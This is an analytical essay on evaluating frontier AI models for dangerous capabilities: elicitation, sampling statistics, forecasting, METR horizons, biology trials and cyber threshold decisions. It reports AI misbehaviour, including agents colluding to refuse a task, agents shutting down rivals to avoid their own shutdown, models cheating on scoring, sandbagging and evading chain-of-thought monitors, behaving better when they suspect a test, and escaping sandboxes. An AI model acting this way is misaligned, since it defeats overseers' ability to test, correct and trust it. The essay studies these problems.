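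Testing the public version of a model could give misleading results. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, like Fable 5, is the Mythos model with broader blocking. When it blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead, so someone who tested Fable's hacking ability through the public product would partly be testing Opus 4.8.

Besides removing refusals, testers need techniques that draw out what a model can do. In its review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers) and best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best). If Juniper solves a problem in 20% of attempts, ten attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time, and an attacker who can recognise a good answer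 can pick out the correct one.

Anthropic said the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low. But an employee who had worked on the policy said in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that there had been significant under-elicitation, though the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That defence was reasonable in 2024, but it gets weaker as models approach the thresholds, because a modest measurement error can then change the decision.

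Even careful testers can't show that they have found the best prompt. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep inventing better tools and techniques after the model's release. Testers also have to choose which ability to elicit, so elicitation does little to reveal one that nobody has imagined.

### How many attempts are enough

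Some abilities show up only occasionally. If Juniper succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is:

chance of missing the ability = (1 − p)ⁿ

For an ability that shows in 1% of attempts, 50 attempts miss it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. With 300 attempts the chance of missing it falls to about 5%. Rarer abilities need far more attempts:

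| True success rate | Missed by 50 attempts | Missed by 300 attempts | Missed by 3,000 attempts | Expected successes in 10,000 uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 60.5% | 4.9% | under 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 74.1% | 5.0% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 74.1% | 1 |

The last column shows why small rates matter. A 50-attempt test will probably miss an ability with a 1% success rate, yet 10,000 uses after release would produce about 100 successes. Those would matter far more if they were working attacks on a power company than if they were wrong answers to homework questions.

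The same formula shows how much a clean result proves. If Juniper fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail every time in about 5% of such tests. In general, zero successes in n attempts rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts, which is feasible for an automated test but not for one that needs experts. If 16 experts each made one attempt and all failed, the true rate could still be about 17%.

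Anthropic's sandbox test used 1,800 scenarios, enough to detect infrequent behavior. Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, or roughly 56 cases. A test with only 20 such scenarios would have had about a 50% chance of finding no cases. Even 1,800 scenarios are too few to distinguish small differences between models, though. The rate for Opus 5.5 was 3.3%, and chance could easily account for that gap.

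All this arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue in real tests. Suppose testers make 300 attempts by giving Juniper 30 tasks ten times each, but Juniper either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, so the repeats add no information. If Juniper can do 1% of tasks of this kind, the test has a 74% chance of missing the ability, although the simple formula gives 5%.

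Most cases lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent attempts as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of attempts at each task and r is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, 300 attempts are worth about 55. Testers with a fixed budget should therefore usually prefer more tasks, and more ways of asking, to more repeats. The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs of one cyber challenge gave good evidence about that challenge and much weaker evidence about others.

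Attempts are not independent after release either, because attackers share prompts that work. A success rate of 1% among the first users can become a much higher rate among those who copy their successful prompts. A determined attacker can also keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Forecasting from trends

Testers could prepare better if they knew roughly when a dangerous ability would appear. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked staff to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would improve test results before the next full assessment. An earlier version had called for a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic later acknowledged that it couldn't make confident predictions about such a buffer with its techniques. It relied on past observations and rough estimates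 instead.

One way to forecast is to combine many benchmarks into a single index and follow its trend. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

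The parameter a measures how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks, as long as the sets overlap enough, and can add harder benchmarks when models saturate the old ones.

Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which presumably works similarly. Mowshowitz says a rise of five points on it roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task. This can hold only for tasks the model usually fails, since a 60% chance can't double. He estimates that Mythos 5.2 improved on Mythos 5.1 by almost one full doubling.

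A trend can speed up through a one-time jump or a lasting change in slope. Suppose an index has been rising by one point a month, and a new model lands six points above the line. If this is a one-time jump, later models will stay about six points above the old line. If the slope has changed to two points a month, the lead will grow to 18 points after another year. Both explanations fit the new model's score equally well when it appears, and only results from later models can distinguish between them.

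Anthropic had reported a one-time jump in capabilities, but its system card for Mythos 5.2 says that a "change of slope" now fits the scores better. The difference affects how often developers need to test, because if progress has doubled in speed, six months allows as much change as a year did before. Anthropic also warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it had not identified a significant acceleration in its development until after it happened.

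A general index is a poor guide to any particular dangerous ability, even when the trend is clear. One reason is that many dangerous tasks require several steps to all go right. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and Juniper succeeds at each with the same independent probability. At 60% per step, the attack works 0.6% of the time, and 50 attempts would probably all fail. At 90% per step, it works 35% of the time. Steady progress on the steps can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its case on misalignment.

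An index also averages over strengths and weaknesses. Mythos 5.2 was more capable overall than its predecessors, but its biology reports still scored poorly for feasibility. If its scientific judgement improved sharply, the danger could rise a lot while the index barely moved. An index built from benchmarks in the relevant area would detect such a change better, which is why Anthropic planned in its 2025 policy to measure effective compute on tasks such as coding and science.

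An unexpected rise in a general capability index is still a good reason to test a model more closely. The developer could give experts more time with the model before release and let them choose what to try.

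## What the tests miss

### When the tasks run out

METR measures how long a task an AI model can handle. It first times skilled contractors on each task. It then gives the tasks to a model and estimates the task length, in human time, at which the model would succeed half the time. This length is the model's 50% *time horizon*. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

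In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are that long. METR warns on its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The range is wide because success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, roughly of the form

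success rate on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply the success rate falls. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.58. Suppose Mythos Preview's success rate falls equally slowly. With a horizon of 8.5 hours it would solve 41% of 16-hour tasks, and with a horizon of 55 hours it would solve 67%. On five tasks, that is the difference between solving about two and about three.

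METR runs each task six times, but the repeats add little information. GPT-5 either always passed or always failed about two-thirds of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours.

The obvious remedy is to build longer tasks. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In its February progress report, it considered even the larger set nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Longer tasks are also slow to build. To time a month-long task properly, METR would have to pay several experts to work on it for a month each, and developers might release a better model in the meantime.

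Cheating makes the results harder still to interpret. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs and has people review them, but it must then decide how to count them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. A range that wide is of little use to a reviewer, but the cheating itself is useful evidence because the model found a route that the task's author had overlooked.

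METR's newest measurement tracks how fast scores rise, so it doesn't need very long tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Reviewers also can't tell from a growth rate which dangerous tasks a model can do today.

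Anthropic's own harder tests are becoming too easy to measure a model's full ability, too. In the extracts that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 system card, the model solves a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. It also gets a near-perfect score on a long task of which earlier models solved half to three-quarters. A near-perfect score establishes a minimum for a model's ability, but reviewers usually need a maximum to rule out that the model has crossed a threshold.

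### How tests differ from use

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Most real work depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with a project. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In this respect, a good test result can overstate what a model would achieve in practice.

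Tests can also understate risk because some behaviour appears only over several days or among several agents. Anthropic described two examples in its August 2026 risk report, and the Chinese news report *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (IT之家, 2026) gives the details.

In one case, researchers told several agents to look for training data that could make a model misaligned and that human reviewers would probably not flag. One agent wrote in their shared notepad that it felt uncomfortable about evading safety monitoring, others followed its lead, and together they refused to do the task. A human supervisor found out three days later, after noticing that the work was going slowly. Anthropic called the episode concerning because such behaviour could cause more serious problems if it became widespread. A test with a single agent could have revealed the objection but not how easily it spread to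 other agents.

In the other, several Mythos 5 agents solving maths problems shared files, tools and a limit on their use of a software service. Some of them shut down other agents while trying to avoid being shut down themselves. IT之家 reports that Anthropic had put them in the shared environment by accident, while ITmedia's Japanese report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes a controlled experiment. If it was an accident, it is the more worrying example, because Anthropic found the behaviour without planning a test for it. A maths test with one agent would have missed the behaviour, because the agent would have had no others to compete with.

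Testers can't try every set of conditions. If Juniper has ten tools and each can be on or off, there are 1,024 combinations before anyone varies the length of the task or the number of agents. Testers can also be wrong about the conditions they set, as Anthropic was when some of its cyber tests turned out to have live internet access.

Developers can partly address this by taking test tasks from real work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. In the simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Codex tasks are much closer to real use than invented puzzles, but staff chose them with older models in mind and will probably trust a stronger model with longer and more sensitive jobs.

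Another approach is to invent many new situations. Researchers at Anthropic tested models in simulated deployments that they had devised, where an agent's failure could do harm. They still found concerning behaviour, even though the company had reported substantial progress on its older tests, in which models had resorted to blackmail. Good results on a known test evidently don't guarantee good behaviour in a new setting. But because the researchers were looking for concerning behaviour, their results are a poor guide to how often it would occur in use.

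### Models that suspect a test

Even a realistic test is a poor guide if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Anthropic's November 2026 models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion that they were being tested unusually often. According to Help Net Security, the company said this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic had earlier found that Sonnet 5, a smaller model, voiced such suspicions significantly more than its predecessors.

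A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. As Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

Unvoiced suspicion can distort a result a lot. Suppose Juniper breaks an important rule in 2% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 80% of test runs. Testers will see a violation rate of only 0.4%. If Juniper voices its suspicion in 30% of all test runs, they can discard those and recalculate, but the rate only rises to about 0.6%, which still underestimates the real rate by a factor of more than three.

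This example assumes that suspicion changes what the model does, but a model with no inclination to break the rule would behave the same whether or not it was suspicious. An Anthropic experiment described by Mowshowitz shows that the motive matters. Researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to pursue reward, so that it often cheated on coding tasks. When they presented a set of tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that the test called for honesty. The same wording made no significant difference before this training. The researchers made the model this way on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a model can hold back bad behaviour because it recognises a test.

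In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests for misalignment. Mowshowitz objects that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. That seems right, since a well-behaved model will pass whether or not it recognises the test. The objection matters for sign-off because reviewers most need to catch dangerously misaligned models.

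A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can also be dangerous, because it may be careless with things that are real. During one of the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite what Anthropic concluded was clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

To compensate, Anthropic draws on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testing and interpretability research, the study of the computations inside a model. The transcripts are probably the most useful of these for everyday behaviour because they record real work, but they will rarely include the high-stakes situations that reviewers worry about most. For Mythos 5.2, the outside testers were the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design. Outside testers may think of situations that Anthropic missed, but the model may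 recognise their tests too.

Interpretability lets researchers look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even if it never says so. Anthropic is also trying to make its tests more realistic, which should help for a while. But a more capable model will presumably be better at noticing what is artificial about them, so testers will have to keep improving the tests to keep them as effective as they are now.

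### Underperformance and hidden reasoning

A model could avoid the expert tests by deliberately underperforming on the cheap early ones. Juniper, for example, might break into only three practice networks when it could break into eight.

In its August risk report, Anthropic suggested two broad reasons why a model might sandbag, according to Kumari. It might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which would presumably lower its score on tests that call for deception. Or it might have a misaligned motive, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct it to underperform. Mowshowitz adds that a model may simply lack motivation. He expects developers to catch conscious sandbagging eventually but is less confident about underperformance from lack of motivation, which he thinks clearly exists to some extent.

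Developers look for sandbagging partly by reading a model's written chain of thought. If the model writes that it plans to fail the test, a monitor can flag the run. This works only as long as the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

OpenAI found that this protection had weakened in GPT-6 Astra. The model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, it deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged, without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Testers can account for sandbagging by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability, but only if they notice it.

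These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what the model can do but only weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned overall than its predecessor and less likely to violate security and safety restrictions. The company also found no evidence of coded reasoning, which it says suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

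OpenAI's reply is reasonable, but the evidence for better alignment depends partly on the monitoring that has weakened:

flags per task = rate of misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour that monitors catch

If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but monitors caught half as much of it, the number of flags would halve. I doubt this explains most of the improvement in the Codex simulation, since OpenAI's monitors examine a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and nobody had asked Astra to hide anything in those tasks. It could still explain some of it. OpenAI says the results show a need for alignment audits that go beyond a model's chain of thought.

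A developer can rely on a clean result only if it can show that its tests would have caught a problem if there had been one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this a reliability claim and argues that current evidence doesn't strongly support the claims AI companies make. A company can test whether its model can fool the tests, but a model that is good at concealment might hide that ability too. It can also run an auditing game, in which one team plants misaligned behaviour in a similar model and another team tries to find it. Success is encouraging, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises naturally.

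Redwood Research points out that a model with coherent misaligned goals may need to be good at concealment for those goals to survive training. Hidden goals of this kind are therefore less likely to exist if models are bad at concealment, but a model that does have them is probably better than most at passing the tests.

### The limits Anthropic admits

Anthropic lists four limitations of its case that the risk from misalignment is low:

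- Its models may be better at concealment than it believes.
- Their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly with scale.
- They may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find, and do more harm, than it expects.

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. It accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Its evidence is that the models perform badly on tests for these capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those tests.

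A model's inclinations could change suddenly even if its abilities improve smoothly. Mowshowitz argues that a model clever enough to understand the consequences of a failed attempt might not try something until it expected to succeed. Suppose Juniper would attempt sabotage only if it thought its chance of success was above 90%. As that estimate rose from 20% to 85% over several versions, testers would see no attempts. The next version might then attempt sabotage regularly, and tests of the earlier versions would have given no warning.

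Misalignment that depends on context is similarly hard to rule out. Anthropic distinguishes it from pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs and so should show up in training or testing. Mowshowitz points out that context-dependent misalignment might appear only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

The developers reply that no single kind of evidence has to be conclusive. For instance, Anthropic gives four reasons to think it would have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its tests for misalignment. When Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert capabilities, the company conceded that this weakened some of its claims. According to Mowshowitz, it still maintained that the remaining evidence was enough to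 support its conclusions.

Combining several kinds of evidence works well if they can fail separately. Suppose a developer has four checks, each of which would miss a dangerous flaw 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, all four will miss it in 0.3⁴ of cases, or about 0.8%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model is good enough at concealment to defeat every check. The chance that all four miss the flaw is then about 10.7%. A fifth check of the same kind would barely help, because most of the remaining risk comes from concealment, which would defeat that check too.

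Anthropic's evidence is somewhere between these extremes. Its experience with earlier models depends little on how well Mythos 5.2 can hide things, since those models were presumably worse at concealment. But that experience is useful only if Mythos 5.2 resembles them, which it wouldn't if models changed suddenly with scale.

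## How a threshold is judged when the evidence is unclear

Reviewers have to decide about a model even when its tests have gaps like these. Suppose Juniper's testers have finished their work on biology, where reaching High means that the model can give novices meaningful help in making a known weapon. The reviewers can come to one of three findings:

- Crossed: the evidence shows that Juniper can do this, so it needs the matching safeguards before it moves on.
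- Not crossed: the evidence shows that Juniper falls short, so it goes ahead with the safeguards it already has.
- Cannot rule out: the evidence fits either answer. If the developer makes a precautionary designation, Juniper needs the same safeguards as a model that has crossed.

When a developer adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous, the burden of proof shifts to showing that the model is safe. Poor tests then lead to more caution, so staff who want a quicker release have a reason to improve them. If the developer instead waited for proof of danger, poor tests would make release easier, because they rarely show anything.

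Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required the company to strengthen a model's protections if the model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Even a model that was probably just under the threshold needed the stronger protections.

### What each mistake costs

Reviewers can make two mistakes. A false alarm puts safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, and a miss leaves them off a model that does. If a miss costs more, reviewers should apply the safeguards even when they think the model is probably harmless. They should do so whenever the chance that it has crossed the threshold is above

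cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a dangerous model would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, reviewers should treat a model as dangerous when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Reviewers who are 90% sure that Juniper is harmless should still treat it as dangerous, because the remaining 10% is above that cutoff. Nobody can reliably quantify these harms, but the frameworks are about harms that kill thousands of people, so the cutoff should probably be low.

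Frequent false alarms still hinder harmless research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. The change was meant to reduce false positives, and Fable 5 still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If the change was sound, most of the earlier blocks had been stopping harmless science. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. A blocked biologist gets an answer from an older model, Opus 5, so each false alarm does less harm than a flat refusal would.

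In cybersecurity, false alarms can reduce safety too, because people who repair software use the same skills as people who attack it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work.

Misses are harder to observe. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This suggests that some people with scientific training will use these models in worrying ways, though it doesn't show that a model gave anyone dangerous help. After a miss, such people would be using a more capable model with weaker protections.

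### The precautionary designations of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a package of measures that included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers to block help with weapons of mass destruction. The company had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these measures, but it had not determined whether Opus 4 did.

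Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers expert red-teaming, several sets of virology problems, tests of getting past DNA-order screening, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. None of the tests put Opus 4 clearly on either side of the threshold, so Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help ASL-3 was meant to prevent. It could, however, rule out the need for the next level of protection above ASL-3.

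The decision was easier because the measures were nearly ready. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on them in anticipation of models that might need them. Using the measures early also let the company find problems before it depended on those measures. The designation was reversible, since Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the measures if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

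A designation protects only the uses a company applies it to. Anthropic had been cautious about the threshold but then left a large gap in the precaution. Its biology classifiers did not run on conversations between its models and its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, as its models approached that threshold, OpenAI had already outlined plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and work with outside experts.

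Both companies had good evidence about how well their models answered questions, but much less about what a novice could do in a laboratory with a model's help, which is what the threshold describes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still treats that model as High in biology only as a precaution, and notes that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. The precaution has lasted 14 months and now covers a far more capable model, so it has become the norm. That may well be the right policy, but reviewers learn little from a designation that every new model receives.

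### Why biology stayed uncertain

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of trial that both companies had lacked. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had no more than ten participants. In this trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

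The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The five tasks used materials suitable for beginners and together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

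The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without AI (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

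Other results lean slightly the other way. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

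The AI group had some trouble getting good help from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences. Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial's designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but only nine people did in total. With so few finishers, the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success; its chance of doing so was only about 36%. Even if AI had doubled the odds, four or fewer of the nine finishers would have been in the AI group in about one trial in seven.

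Suppose reviewers had initially seen a 50% chance that the models doubled a novice's odds and a 50% chance that they made no difference. After this result, they should still put the chance of a doubling at about 30%. With a cutoff of 5%, they would keep the safeguards.

The trial is directly relevant to one of the 2025 designations because participants could use several models, including Claude Opus 4 with its safety classifiers off. The results suggest that Anthropic's precaution may have been a false alarm for complete beginners, but they are much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using them to estimate the worst-case risk, partly because models, tools and users' skills are all improving.

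Slow trials like this one can help confirm a danger but can rarely clear a new model. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and developers had released better models by then. If the 2025 models had helped novices a great deal, reviewers could have assumed that their successors would too, but a weak result for the 2025 models does not show that their successors are equally unhelpful.

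Developers therefore fall back on faster tests, which produce more alarming results. OpenAI ran four tests for High capability on Astra, and the model exceeded the company's warning score on three. On one set of virology problems, the average expert scored 22% and Astra scored 56%. But OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, and answering questions well is different from guiding a beginner through lab work.

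One of the three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63%), below the warning score of 80%. On another 16, it refused or gave a deliberately incomplete answer. OpenAI counted those as correct because the model might have been able to answer them, which raised the score to 90%. The company was applying "cannot rule out" reasoning to individual questions before anyone had judged whether the model reached the threshold.

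### Astra and the meaning of "Critical"

Astra's cybersecurity assessment began with the same uncertainty but ended in a firm finding. OpenAI's framework gives two alternative conditions for Critical. The *exploit condition* concerns attacks on individual systems, and nearly every phrase in it narrows what counts:

| Words in the exploit condition | What they require |
| --- | --- |
| "identify and develop" | The model finds the flaw and also builds the attack |
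| "functional zero-day exploits" | The attack works and uses a flaw that the software's makers don't know about |
| "of all severity levels" | The attacks range up to the most damaging |
| "in many" | The model succeeds against more than a few systems, though the definition has no number |
| "hardened real-world critical systems" | The targets are well-protected products that people depend on, rather than practice networks |
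| "without human intervention" | Nobody helps |

A model meets the *strategy condition* if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. It acted on preliminary evidence rather than waiting for more. It paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It also arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

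In the following weeks, OpenAI collected better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. The company suspected that the score was inflated because Astra had seen relevant material in training, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one.

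OpenAI then built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, too late for Astra to have learned about them in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers.

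Other tests showed a similar improvement. On 22 challenges modelled on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses to contain its own models, Astra succeeded at 10 and Sol at one.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack widely used, hardened software in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the software and ordinary research tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. Astra could use up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the browser build they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

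Irregular, a security company that tests AI systems, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and it found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It was the company's first model to do so.

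### Which evidence settled it

OpenAI said it based its conclusion on the evidence "all together" and did not single out any test. The expert-led tests probably mattered most, because they match the definition most closely. In those tests, Astra found unknown flaws in real, well-protected products and turned them into working attacks.

Even without contamination, the perfect score on ExploitBench could not have settled whether the exploit condition was met, because the benchmark covers known flaws and the condition concerns unknown ones. The replacement set removed most of the doubt about memorisation, but it was also built around known flaws in a single piece of software. Its most relevant result was the discovery of two new flaws, which the test did not require.

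Even the expert-led tests leave it unclear whether Astra met every part of the definition. OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, which is weak evidence for "many" unless Irregular's findings also count. A person also noticed that the first browser attack was against an easier version and made Astra try again. That intervention was small, but a strict reader of "without human intervention" could object to it.

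OpenAI seems to have read the definition less strictly. Its public explanation of Critical describes a model working "without a person guiding each step", which allows some human involvement, and omits the phrase "all severity levels". This reading makes it easier to classify a model as Critical, so any error is likely to be a false alarm.

Irregular's failures would have been a poor reason to avoid the designation, because seven challenges are too few to establish much. A model able to solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular's budget or its idea of a hardened target may also have differed from OpenAI's. By September the designation also added relatively little burden, since OpenAI had spent more than three weeks preparing Astra's safeguards on the assumption that it might be Critical.

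### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Anthropic treats its recent Mythos models as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

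Anthropic's confidence about CB-2 has varied. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of its assessment of Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives several reasons for the finding: a tendency to overcomplicate plans, poor judgement about which plans were feasible, and weakness at work that needed new approaches. In June, Anthropic called its finding for Mythos 5 much less clear than those for earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version.

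In May 2025, Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason to apply a higher standard to Opus 4. In September 2026, it reported uncertainty about CB-2 but still found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed that threshold. A change of policy may partly explain the difference. According to *Section 2*, a page of the same outside summary, the policy version Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

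An overall assessment reflects the fact that risk doesn't jump when a model crosses a line, and it lets reviewers take account of existing safeguards. Fable already blocks most biology research tasks, so a wrong finding on CB-2 would not leave the public model unprotected. But this approach drops the 2025 rule that doubt alone was enough to require stronger measures. Reviewers now have to decide each time how much doubt is acceptable, usually while colleagues are waiting to release a model.

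### What result would have changed the finding?

Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. In the 16-hour exercise with experts, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited research with little bearing on the problem and treated minor variations on existing work as new.

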